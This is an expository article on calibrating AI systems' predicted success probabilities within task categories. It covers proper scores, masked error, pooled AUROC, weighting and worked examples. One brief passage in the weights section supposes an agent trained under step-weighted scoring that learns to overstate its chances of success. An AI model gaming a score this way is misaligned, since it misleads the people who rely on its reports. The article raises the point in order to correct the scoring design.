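# Calibration of predicted success probabilities within task categories

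## Success probabilities, proper scores and calibration

A success probability is the chance, between 0 and 1, that a given AI system, or a person using one, will complete a given task. The system can supply this number itself. For example, a language model can answer "70%" when asked how likely it is to fix a certain bug. Statisticians can also estimate such probabilities from past results. One much-cited example is a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Naam (2026) explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR measures tasks by how long a human would need for them, and that the chart gives the length of task an AI can complete at a set likelihood, generally 50% or 80%. Human forecasters also assign probabilities to results that nobody has measured yet, such as a coming model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks).

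People want success probabilities for practical reasons. An engineer deciding whether to give a task to an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) wants to know how likely the agent is to complete it. Someone judging risk wants to know how likely a system is to manage something dangerous. An evaluator planning a test can save money by leaving out tasks that the system will almost surely pass or almost surely fail.

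All of this depends on calibration, which means that tasks given a 70% chance of success succeed about 70% of the time. But predictions can be calibrated overall without being calibrated within any one kind of task.

Success rates can differ widely between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, gives estimates for its own research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of the October research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI also estimated success rates by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. Someone who predicts 46% for every two-to-four-hour task could be almost exactly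 right about the overall success rate. But if the rates by type held for tasks of that length, the prediction would be 33 points too low for monitoring and 21 points too high for serving code.

The figures do not cover the same set of tasks. The 46% is for October and for one band of task length. The 79% and 25% are for August 1 to October 18, and EconoTimes does not give the length of the tasks behind them. So 46% is not the average of the other two, and the three figures can't be used to work out how much of the work was monitoring.

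Changes in the mix of work over time also cause problems. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, half the October rate, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents in the meantime. If they assign more monitoring and less serving code, the overall rate rises without any agent getting better. A predictor tuned to last month's overall rate would then be wrong this month, even though the rate for each type of task had not changed.

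There is also the question of what counts as success. In the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an AI agent classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. A prediction about such a task means little until somebody decides whether a rescued task is a success. (OpenAI updated its method for November, so the September details may not all carry over.)

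### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Write p for the predicted probability and Y for the result, with Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure. The Brier score for one task is

(p − Y)²

and the Brier score for a set of tasks is the average of these. The name comes from Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who says 0.5 every time gets 0.25 no matter what happens. Published numbers are sometimes twice as large, because Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes and so runs from 0 to 2. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, use that version.

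The logarithmic score is −ln p if the task succeeds and −ln(1 − p) if it fails. Lower is again better.

Both are proper scores, which means that a predictor gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Take one task with a true success probability of 0.7. With probability 0.7 the predictor's Brier score is (1 − p)², and with probability 0.3 it is p². The expected score is therefore

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

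The squared term is zero at p = 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so reporting any other probability worsens the expected score. The remaining 0.21 comes from uncertainty about how the task will turn out, and no choice of p removes it.

Absolute error, the distance between p and Y, fails this test. Its expected value for the same task is 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises, so a predictor who believes the probability is 0.7 minimizes the expected error by reporting 1.

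| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.304 |
| 1 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.300 |

The logarithmic loss and the Brier score differ in practice mainly in how heavily they penalize confident errors. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that a single case in which the predictor gave zero probability to what then happened makes the logarithmic loss infinite, and that cases close to this can dominate an average. The Brier score is bounded, so one very bad prediction among a thousand tasks has a limited effect on the average.

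The Brier score's upper bound is less of an advantage for rare events. Suppose a system has a true chance of 0.001 of completing some dangerous task, and a forecaster says 0.01, ten times too high. The expected Brier score rises from 0.00100 to 0.00108, a difference that almost any evaluation would miss. The expected logarithmic score nearly doubles, from 0.0079 to 0.0146. An evaluator who cares about the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 has good reason to compute both scores.

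### Calibration, reliability diagrams, ECE and AUROC

In symbols, a predictor is calibrated if, for every value p that it uses,

E[Y | p] = p

or in words, the tasks that receive the prediction p succeed at the rate p. No single forecast can settle whether this holds. If it stays dry after an 80% forecast of rain, the forecast may still have been a good one, and only a long run of 80% forecasts can tell.

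Weather forecasters were checking calibration by 1920, when Hallenbeck published a table, reproduced by Silva Filho and colleagues, of 123 rain forecasts sorted by predicted probability into bins ten percentage points wide. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% (53%), and after 7 of the 31 between 20% and 29% (23%). A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Most of Hallenbeck's points lie a little above it, because it rained somewhat more often than he had forecast.

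The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |mean prediction in bin k − success rate in bin k|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k and N is the total number of predictions. If all of Hallenbeck's forecasts were at the centres of their bins, his ECE would be about 0.049, meaning a typical forecast would be off by about five percentage points.

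The ECE depends on the choice of bins, though. Merging his ten bins into two, one below 50% and one above, lowers it to about 0.032, even though the forecasts and the weather are the same. His forecasts were slightly too high in some of the bins below 50% and slightly too low in others, and these errors partly cancel when the bins are merged. Very narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds too few cases to give a steady rate. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning rule. It is also not a proper score, because a predictor can reduce it to zero by giving the overall success rate for every task.

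That predictor lacks discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, halving them all would leave it unchanged but could ruin the predictor's calibration.

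### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to take it apart. Sort the tasks into groups so that every task in group k has the same prediction pₖ. Let oₖ be the success rate in that group and ō the success rate overall. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

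The first term, reliability, is the squared gap between prediction and success rate, so despite its name, a lower value is better. The second term, resolution, measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate. It is subtracted, so the score is lower when the predictor separates easy tasks from hard ones. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the tasks and is the same for every predictor.

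Suppose a predictor assigns a success probability of 0.8 to 50 tasks, of which 35 succeed, and 0.3 to another 50, of which 10 succeed. The success rates of the two groups are 0.7 and 0.2, and the overall rate is 0.45.

- Reliability: ½(0.8 − 0.7)² + ½(0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.0100
- Resolution: ½(0.7 − 0.45)² + ½(0.2 − 0.45)² = 0.0625
- Uncertainty: 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475

The Brier score is 0.0100 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.195. A second predictor that assigns 0.45 to all hundred tasks is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero against 0.10 for the first. But it has no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.2475, and its AUROC is 0.5, compared with about 0.75 for the first. The first predictor is still better for choosing which tasks to delegate, and its miscalibration is easy to correct by subtracting 0.1 from every prediction.

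The formula is exact only when all predictions in a group are identical. When a bin combines different predictions, such as 0.71 and 0.78, small extra terms appear. Silva Filho and colleagues use a two-term split into calibration loss (Murphy's reliability) and refinement loss (uncertainty minus resolution, 0.185 in the example above). This split works for proper scores in general.

### Calibration within a category

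Recalibrating a classifier does not always make its predictions correct, as a small example in the same survey shows. A classifier sorts ten items into three classes and gives six of the items the same prediction. Recalibration changes the predicted probability of the first class to 1/6 for all six, which is correct for them as a group. But the true probability is 1/2 for two of these items and zero for the other four. The recalibrated predictor is therefore wrong about all six, even though it would lie exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram.

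Conditional calibration rules this out for any grouping that the evaluator can name. Let g be the task category, such as a subject, a benchmark or a level of difficulty. The requirement is

E[Y | p, g] = p

A predictor is calibrated within categories if, among the tasks in each category g that receive the prediction p, a share p succeed. Such a predictor is also calibrated overall, because the overall success rate at p is a weighted average of the category rates at p. But a predictor can be calibrated overall and miscalibrated in every category, because category rates above and below p can average to p. A proper score averaged over all tasks is likewise a weighted average of the average scores in each category.

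The difference can change decisions. Silva Filho and colleagues give the standard rule for acting on a calibrated probability: divide the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative, and act when the probability is above the result. If a failed delegation costs three times as much as manually doing a job the agent could have done, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A manager who predicts a 46% chance of success for every job would delegate nothing, while one who knows the success rates by type, and can assume they apply to the jobs at hand, would delegate the monitoring (79%) but not the serving code (25%).

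How finely to divide tasks into categories is a matter of judgement. A predictor may be calibrated when the evaluator sorts tasks by subject but not when the same evaluator sorts them by length. If each task is its own category, p must equal the true probability of success on that task, which a single success or failure cannot verify. Small categories also bring sampling error. The evaluator must not choose the categories after looking at the results, because in a category such as "tasks the system failed", any predictor that gave a probability above zero would be overconfident.

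### Two meanings of "elicitation"

Results can differ by elicitation setting as well as by category, but "elicitation" has two meanings. In forecasting research, it means getting a probability from someone, which includes choosing how to word the question and when to ask it. In AI testing, it mostly means getting a system to perform as well as it can, with better prompts, tools or more computing power. The terms "prediction settings" and "capability settings" reduce the risk of confusion.

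Prediction settings include when the evaluator asks the model for its probability of success. For example, the evaluator might ask before the model writes a program, and again after the program is finished but before the tests are run. The model might give 0.8 the first time and 0.55 the second. Both predictions are about the same program, so the evaluator can score them against the same test result, and any difference in Brier score comes only from the predictions.

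A success probability needs a stated capability setting, which includes the tools the model can use. For example, a model's success rate on some set of tasks might rise from 40% to 70% if it can run its code and read the error messages. A prediction of 0.4 that was well calibrated without the tool would then be 30 percentage points too low, though the predictor has not become any worse. Murphy's uncertainty term would also change, from 0.24 to 0.21, so raw Brier scores from the two settings would not be comparable.

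If a model states its odds of success and then works on the task in the same conversation, the estimate is part of its context and can affect the outcome. A low estimate might lead the model to try less or to check its work more. Asking for the estimate in a separate conversation avoids this problem.

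## Splitting a score by task category: a worked example

Suppose an AI system attempts 100 software tasks and succeeds at 80 of them, then attempts 100 security tasks and succeeds at 40. Before each attempt, a predictor gave the system a 0.6 chance of success. The system succeeded at 120 of the 200 tasks, or 60%, so the predictor was perfectly calibrated overall. Its reliability diagram would have one point, on the diagonal.

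Yet 0.6 was 20 percentage points too low for software and 20 points too high for security. Splitting the Brier score by category brings this out:

| | Software | Security | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Prediction | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Reliability term | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Each success adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the total and each failure adds 0.6² = 0.36. Software has 80 successes and 20 failures, which gives an average of 0.20. Security has 40 and 60, which gives 0.28. (Murphy's resolution term is zero in every column, because the predictor never varies its prediction.)

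The pooled Brier score, 0.24, is the average of the two category scores. The pooled reliability term is zero, although both categories have a reliability term of 0.04. The pooled uncertainty term is 0.24, which is 0.04 higher than the average for the two categories, because the pooled calculation treats the difference in success rates between software and security as unavoidable. Anyone who knows a task's category can avoid this extra uncertainty by predicting 0.8 for software and 0.4 for security, which would score 0.20.

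The table also shows why raw Brier scores are a poor way to find the worst-calibrated category. Security scores 0.08 worse than software, even though the predictions were equally miscalibrated in both. The gap arises because security results are harder to predict, since a 40% success rate is closer to a coin toss than an 80% one.

### Masked error

The overall score S is the average of the category scores S_g, weighted by each category's share of the tasks, w_g:

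S = Σ w_g S_g

Reliability needs more care. Write c for the success rate among all tasks with prediction p, and r for the success rate among tasks that have prediction p and also belong to category g:

c = E[Y | p]  and  r = E[Y | p, g]

The error within a category is p − r, which is the sum of p − c and c − r. Squaring the sum and averaging over tasks gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(p − c)(c − r). Among tasks with the same prediction, p − c is a constant, and c − r averages to zero because c is the average of the category rates. So the cross term vanishes, leaving

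E[(p − r)²] = E[(p − c)²] + E[(c − r)²]

The left side is within-category reliability, and the first term on the right is pooled reliability. The last term is the masked error. It is the variance of the category success rates among tasks with the same prediction, averaged over predictions:

masked error = E[Var(E[Y | p, g] | p)]

A variance is never negative, so splitting by category cannot make a predictor look better calibrated on this measure. In the example, 0.04 = 0 + 0.04.

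Masked error occurs only when tasks from different categories share a prediction. Categories can have very different success rates without any masked error, as long as their tasks get different predictions. The formula is familiar from the analysis of variance, which splits variation into parts between and within groups. Allen, Ferro and Kwasniok describe decompositions of proper scores as a broad generalisation of that method in *A conditional decomposition of proper scores* (2023). They used one to find the circumstances in which Swiss temperature forecasts were biased, and then to choose extra information for correcting the forecasts.

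An evaluator can make the same comparison with the ECE. In the example, the pooled ECE is 0 and the within-category ECE is 0.20. But errors cancel in the pooled ECE only when they have opposite signs. If the predictor had given 0.9 for every task, it would have been 0.1 too high for software and 0.5 too high for security, an average of 0.3. The pooled error would also be 0.3, so the masked error measured with the ECE would be 0. Measured with squared errors, it would still be 0.04, since the within-category term is (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13 and the pooled term is 0.3² = 0.09.

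### The logarithmic version and grouping loss

The logarithmic score has a masked error too. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, derive an identity that covers every proper score. They compare what someone could predict at different levels of information. A person who knows only p can do no better than to say c, and a person who also knows the category can do no better than r. The expected score is then the sum of three quantities:

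- the loss from saying p when c was available,
- the loss from knowing only p when the category was available too,
- the uncertainty that remains once both are known.

For the Brier score these are 0, 0.04 and 0.20 in the example, which add up to 0.24.

For the logarithmic score, the middle quantity is the conditional mutual information I(Y; g | p), which measures how much learning the category reduces our uncertainty about success once we know p. Predicting 0.6 for everything has an expected logarithmic score of 0.673. Predicting each category's rate scores 0.500 on software and 0.673 on security, an average of 0.587. The difference is 0.086 nats, where a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Knowing the category therefore removes about 13% of the uncertainty that remains after the prediction.

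The logarithmic score penalizes the two mistakes slightly differently. The loss from predicting 0.6 is 0.092 nats for software and 0.081 nats for security, while under the Brier score it is 0.04 for both.

Masked error is part of grouping loss, which Kull and Flach (2015) describe in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* as the loss from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Measuring all of it requires knowing the true success probability of every task. Splitting the score by category measures only the part due to differences between categories. For example, the 80% success rate on software might come from 50 tasks that the system always completes and 50 that it completes 60% of the time. Giving all 100 tasks the same prediction would then add 0.02 to the overall grouping loss, bringing it to 0.06.

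Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) prove in *Beyond Calibration* that this holds in general. Any division of the cases into regions splits the grouping loss into a part that the regions explain and a part that remains inside them. Neither part can be negative, so the explained part is a lower bound on the total. They give the example of a cancer-risk classifier that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group in which 60% of people have cancer. The group could still consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. The masked error would then be 0.16, four times as large as in the software and security example.

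Dividing categories more finely can raise the true masked error but never lower it. It also raises the estimate through chance. Suppose an evaluator randomly sorts the 200 tasks into 20 categories of ten. The categories' observed success rates will differ by chance, and the apparent masked error will average about 0.023, more than half of the real 0.04. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for this bias in their estimator, and an evaluator with small categories needs a similar correction.

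Binning can also make masked error appear where there is none. Suppose a predictor correctly gives 0.7 for one category and 0.5 for another. If the evaluator bins both predictions together and treats them as 0.6, the categories seem to be off by ten points in opposite directions, with a masked error of 0.01. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate this extra grouping loss and subtract it.

### What recalibration can fix

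The usual remedy for a miscalibrated predictor is to learn a correction from past results, such as replacing 0.9 with 0.75. This kind of correction uses only the prediction. In the software and security example, it has to replace 0.6 with a single number for all 200 tasks, and the best number is 0.6. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, in general, recalibration can remove the pooled reliability term but cannot directly reduce the grouping loss, because the prediction no longer contains the information needed to separate the cases.

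A small example from Kull and Flach separates miscalibration from grouping loss. A model gives four cases a probability of 0.9, but two of them have a true probability of 1 and the other two 0.5. It gives another four cases 0.3, but each has a true probability of 0.5. On the 0-to-1 scale, its Brier score is 0.25, made up of 0.031 from miscalibration, 0.031 from grouping and 0.188 that no model could avoid. Replacing 0.3 with 0.4 roughly halves the miscalibration, to 0.016. The grouping loss stays at 0.031, as it would even after perfect recalibration.

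Real classifiers show the same pattern. A classifier's confidence is its predicted probability that its own answer is correct, so it can be compared with the share of answers that are correct. Kelly and Smyth (2022) made this comparison in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* for groups defined by a variable such as age. Their variable-based calibration error (VECE) is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy at each value of the variable. In the software and security example, VECE would be 0.20 even though ECE is zero.

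In one test, Kelly and Smyth used a neural network that predicts from 1994 US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Before recalibration, the network was almost 100% confident at every age, and its ECE and VECE by age were both 20.67%. The two measures were equal because the network was always overconfident. Kelly and Smyth prove that they agree whenever all the errors run in one direction, both by confidence and by the variable. A standard recalibration method reduced the ECE to 1.65%, but the VECE only to 9.59%. The network was now overconfident for people aged 35 to 65 and underconfident for everyone else, and these errors cancelled out in the ECE.

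Kelly and Smyth then used a small decision tree to divide people by age and recalibrated each group separately. The VECE fell to 2.11%, with no loss of accuracy and almost no change in the ECE (1.64%).

Pooled recalibration, which ignores the variable, sometimes works well enough. For a language model that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative, it reduced the VECE for review length from 1.93% to 0.37%. Including review length in the recalibration reduced the error only slightly more, to 0.23%. Pooled recalibration may still leave a serious error for other variables, so an evaluator has to check.

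In theory, the gap can be very large. Kelly and Smyth prove that a classifier choosing between two answers can have an ECE of zero and a VECE as high as 25%. The limit is 25% because such a classifier's confidence in its chosen answer is never below 50%. Predicted success probabilities for tasks can be below 50%, so this limit doesn't apply to them. If a system always succeeds in one category and always fails in another of equal size, a constant prediction of 0.5 has an ECE of zero but is off by 50 points in each category.

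VECE can miss errors too, because it averages all the predictions at each value of the variable. Suppose a predictor assigns 0.9 to half the software tasks and 0.7 to the other half, but both halves succeed 80% of the time. Its VECE for software is zero. Conditional calibration would detect the error because it also groups tasks by prediction.

### Settings in place of categories

The derivation also holds when g is a setting instead of a type of task. One example is a capability setting, such as whether the system can run its code. If the system succeeds in 80% of 100 attempts where it can run its code and 40% of 100 attempts where it cannot, and the predictor gives 0.6 every time, all the numbers are the same as in the first table.

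Prediction settings work a little differently, because the same results appear more than once. Return to the 200 software and security tasks, and suppose the evaluator asks the system for its chance of success both before and after each attempt:

| | Software (80% succeed) | Security (40% succeed) | Mean prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
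| After the attempt | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.22 |

The evaluator now has 400 predictions. The 0.4 and 0.8 predictions match the observed success rates. Half of the 0.6 predictions were made before the attempt on software tasks, which succeed 80% of the time, and half were made after the attempt on security tasks, which succeed 40% of the time. Together, these tasks succeed 60% of the time, so every point on the pooled reliability diagram is on the diagonal.

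But the system is underconfident by ten points before the attempt and overconfident by ten afterwards. The reliability term is 0.02 in each setting and zero in the pooled data, so the masked error is 0.02. The Brier score is also the same in both settings, at 0.22. An evaluator who wants to know whether the system is overconfident or underconfident has to report the overconfidence gap for each setting separately. When estimating the precision of these figures, the evaluator should count 200 independent tasks, since asking about each task twice does not produce new results.

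Settings can affect the grader as well as the predictor. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compares a scorer's labels with those of an AI rater, Mistral Large 3, on responses collected under several kinds of prompt. The two agreed on 266 of 288 responses, or 92%. But the scorer's false-positive rate, taking the AI rater's labels as correct, ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. An evaluator could not tell from the overall agreement rate whether the scorer was equally reliable under every prompt. The samples were small, and the largest pairwise difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the true spread may be much narrower.

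### Changing the mix of tasks

The predictor in the original example looked calibrated only because half of the tasks were software and half were security. If 20% are software and 80% are security, the overall success rate becomes

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48

and the same predictions of 0.6 now look overconfident by 12 points. With the proportions reversed, they look underconfident by 12 points.

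| Share of software tasks | Overall success rate | Overconfidence gap | Pooled reliability | Masked error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 80% | 0.72 | −0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0256 | 0.216 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.240 |
| 20% | 0.48 | +0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0256 | 0.264 |
| 0% | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.280 |

Pooled reliability and masked error add up to 0.04 in every row. The predictor is always wrong by 20 points, and the mix only determines how much of the error shows up in the pooled figure. (The total is constant here because the errors in the two categories are the same size. Otherwise it would also change with the mix.)

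An evaluator who saw the 12-point gap might recalibrate the predictor to 0.48. This would remove the overall overconfidence and improve the Brier score from 0.264 to about 0.250, but the error on software would grow from 20 points to 32. A predictor that gives 0.8 for software and 0.4 for security stays calibrated under any mix of the two categories, as long as the success rate within each doesn't change.

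How an evaluator samples tasks can also change the mix. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, 67% of the scorer's positive labels under a neutral prompt were correct in a sample of hard cases, compared with 96% in a representative sample. An evaluator who tests predictions only on the tasks that seemed hardest to predict may get a similarly unrepresentative figure.

### False skill from differing success rates

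Pooling hid a mistake in the software and security example. It can also overstate how well a predictor separates successes from failures within a category. Suppose the system completes 90 of 100 easy tasks and 10 of 100 hard tasks, and the predictor assigns 0.9 to every easy task and 0.1 to every hard one. The predictor is perfectly calibrated in each category. Its AUROC is 0.9 across all 200 tasks but only 0.5 within each category, because every task in a category gets the same probability.

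The pooled AUROC is 0.90. To see why, compare each of the 100 successes with each of the 100 failures, which makes 10,000 pairs:

- In 8,100 pairs, the success is an easy task and the failure is a hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 1,800 pairs, both tasks are from the same category and the predictions tie.
- In 100 pairs, a hard task succeeded and an easy one failed, so the ranking is wrong.

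Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90. The predictor also appears skilful by its Brier score, which is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always predicting the overall success rate. But it has no skill relative to a baseline that predicts each category's own success rate, because its predictions are the same as that baseline's.

Meteorologists have also run into this problem. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands where nobody can forecast the weather, so forecasters can only draw random temperatures from each island's normal range. One island's average temperature is above zero and the other's is equally far below. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. The forecasts should have shown no skill, but when the data from both islands were pooled, they showed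 more skill the further apart the islands' climates were, because the scoring method credited the forecasters with knowing which island was warmer.

Hamill had already met the effect in a result he and his colleagues published in 2000, which made five-day wind-speed forecasts seem much more skilful than experience would suggest. Hamill and Juras also found a large effect in real rain forecasts for the United States in January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, which rates yes-or-no forecasts after allowing for hits that would happen by chance. For forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day, pooling all locations gave a score of about 0.415. Sorting the locations into six groups by how often that much rain fell, then averaging the groups' scores weighted by group size, gave about 0.28.

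They mainly advise calculating skill separately for groups with similar event rates, then averaging the results if a single number is necessary. Another option is to change the question so that every group has the same rate, for example by asking whether the temperature will be above the local median. They also recommend checking that a forecast based only on local averages scores zero. The equivalent check is easy to run on an AI evaluation by using each category's past success rate as the forecast for all its tasks and calculating skill with the chosen measure.

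Pooled and within-category scores can differ greatly when each task is its own category and an AI agent attempts it several times. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests a predictor that uses the difficulty of each task but no information about the agent's current attempt. The predictor's AUROC is 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that do use information about the current attempt reach pooled AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75 but only 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks, so they can barely distinguish failing from successful attempts at the same task.

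Pairs from the same task have little effect on a pooled AUROC because there are few of them. In the easy and hard example, they are 18% of the total. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which examines certainty signals in language models' reasoning, finds that on average 99% of the pairs compare answers to different questions. One signal has an AUROC of 0.583 within questions, 0.801 across them and 0.799 pooled. If the system attempts each task only once, no pairs come from the same task. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that an evaluator with such data can only test whether a predictor adds anything to a baseline that uses only the question.

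Pooling can reverse the ranking of two predictors. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates this risk to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose a second predictor ignores whether a task is easy or hard, and gives a high rating to 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures in each category. Its AUROC is 0.80 both within each category and pooled. The first predictor has a higher pooled AUROC (0.90) but a lower one within categories (0.50).

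Which predictor is better depends on the decision. A manager choosing between easy and hard tasks should prefer the first, because its predictions reflect a real difference between the categories. But it would not help a reviewer decide which results to trust among hard tasks the system has already attempted.

### Weights

Any overall score depends on how much each category counts. Suppose a benchmark has 900 software tasks and 100 security tasks, with the same success rates as before and predictions of 0.6 throughout. If every task counts equally, the Brier score is 0.208 and the predictor looks underconfident by 16 percentage points. If each category counts equally, the Brier score is 0.24 and the predictor looks calibrated. Neither weighting is wrong, but an evaluator who wants to know how the predictions will perform in use should weight each category by how often people will give the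 system that kind of task.

An overall skill score is a weighted average of the groups' skill scores, but the weights depend on more than group size. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, show that a group's weight is its share of the cases multiplied by the ratio of the reference forecast's error in that group to its overall error. In one of their invented examples, two groups of equal size have skill scores of 0.15 and 0.08, but the overall score is 0.09 because the reference forecast has a much larger error in the lower-scoring group. Raising the higher score from 0.15 to 0.58 increases the overall score to only 0.13. In the software and security example, if the reference is each category's own success rate, software has a weight of 0.4 and security 0.6, even though they have the same number of tasks.

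The problem is harder in forecasting tournaments, because their questions cover many topics and stay open for different lengths of time. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, studied four forecasting systems in a tournament run for US intelligence agencies. The systems updated their forecasts daily on 76 questions, which stayed open for an average of 118 days. The organisers averaged the daily scores for each question and then averaged across questions, so that each question counted equally. Weighting every daily forecast equally would have let the longest questions dominate the result.

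Murphy's decomposition assumes equal weights, so Merkle and Hartman derived a version that allows any weights that sum to 1. It has the same three terms, but it weights each bin by the total weight of its forecasts instead of their number, and it also weights the observed rates. In the tournament, each daily forecast had a weight of 1 divided by the product of the number of questions and the number of days its question was open.

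The decomposition helped explain the ranking. On the 0-to-2 scale, the system with the worst overall score (0.353) discriminated best but was the worst calibrated. Its miscalibration term was 0.198, compared with 0.136 to 0.149 for the others. Its forecasts might be the most useful of the four after recalibration.

Because the questions covered mixed topics, "answer A" might mean a war in one question and a rise in share prices in the next, so the rate at which answer A came true had no real meaning. Merkle and Hartman repeatedly shuffled the order of the answers and averaged the results, which pushes the base rate towards 0.5 for yes-or-no questions. They acknowledge that this base rate is artificial, and that calibration and discrimination take on a more general meaning, not tied to any particular kind of event. Predictions of task success don't need the shuffling, since "success" is always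 the same answer. But their overall base rate is also partly artificial, because it depends on which tasks the evaluator chose to include.

The choice between counting forecasts equally and counting questions equally also comes up when an AI agent states its chance of success at every step of a task. Equal weight for each task stops long attempts from dominating, but it can reward dishonest predictions if the length of an attempt depends on the result. Suppose 60% of attempts succeed, successes take 10 steps and failures take 40. At step 5 there is no sign yet of how an attempt will end, so the honest prediction is 0.6. But each step of a successful attempt has a weight of 1/10, and each step of a failed one only 1/40. The prediction with the best expected score is therefore

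(0.6 × 1/10) / (0.6 × 1/10 + 0.4 × 1/40) ≈ 0.86

An agent trained on this score would learn to overstate its chances early on. Giving every step equal weight, or scoring all attempts at a fixed step that they all reach, keeps 0.6 as the best answer at step 5.

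## A low overall error that hides larger errors by task: the Zuse models

The software and security example was invented, but three real models show the same kind of cancellation. *Zuse* (Imam, November 2026) reports tests of decision models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A decision model reads a document and a question and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, without writing text. A company might use one to route support tickets or check whether a message breaks its rules. The model picks the answer with the highest probability, and its confidence in that answer is its success probability for the question.

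Imam's European test suite has 20,044 rows, each a question about a text. The rows come from 11 sources and cover 27 languages and nine task groups, including reading comprehension, topic classification, general knowledge, banking requests and Swiss court rulings. In the grammar tasks, the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable in a Nordic language.

The 27B model answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, with a pooled ECE of 0.016. Imam also calculated the ECE for each source and averaged the results, weighting each source by its number of rows. This average was 0.035, more than twice the pooled figure. The difference between the two, 0.019, is the masked error measured with the ECE.

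| Rows (27B model) | ECE | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| All rows pooled | 0.016 | mixed |
| Each source separately, weighted average | 0.035 | mixed |
| Source with the lowest error | 0.007 | not given |
| Exam questions (multilingual MMLU) | 0.079 | overconfident |
| Grammar | 0.082 | underconfident |
| Norwegian quiz | 0.091 | overconfident |

All three models were overconfident on the knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar. The overconfidence gap ranged from −7.1 to +9.1 percentage points across sources for the 27B model and reached +14.4 points for the 4B model.

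Suppose the model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 quiz answers and 100 grammar judgements, and 71 of the quiz answers and 87 of the judgements are right. Overall, 158 out of 200 are right, or 79%, because the model's nine points of overconfidence on the quiz almost cancel its seven points of underconfidence on grammar.

Chance explains some of the rise from 0.016 to 0.035, as it would with any split into smaller groups, but it can't explain the largest errors. With 1,000 rows from a source, chance would rarely move the overconfidence gap by more than about three points.

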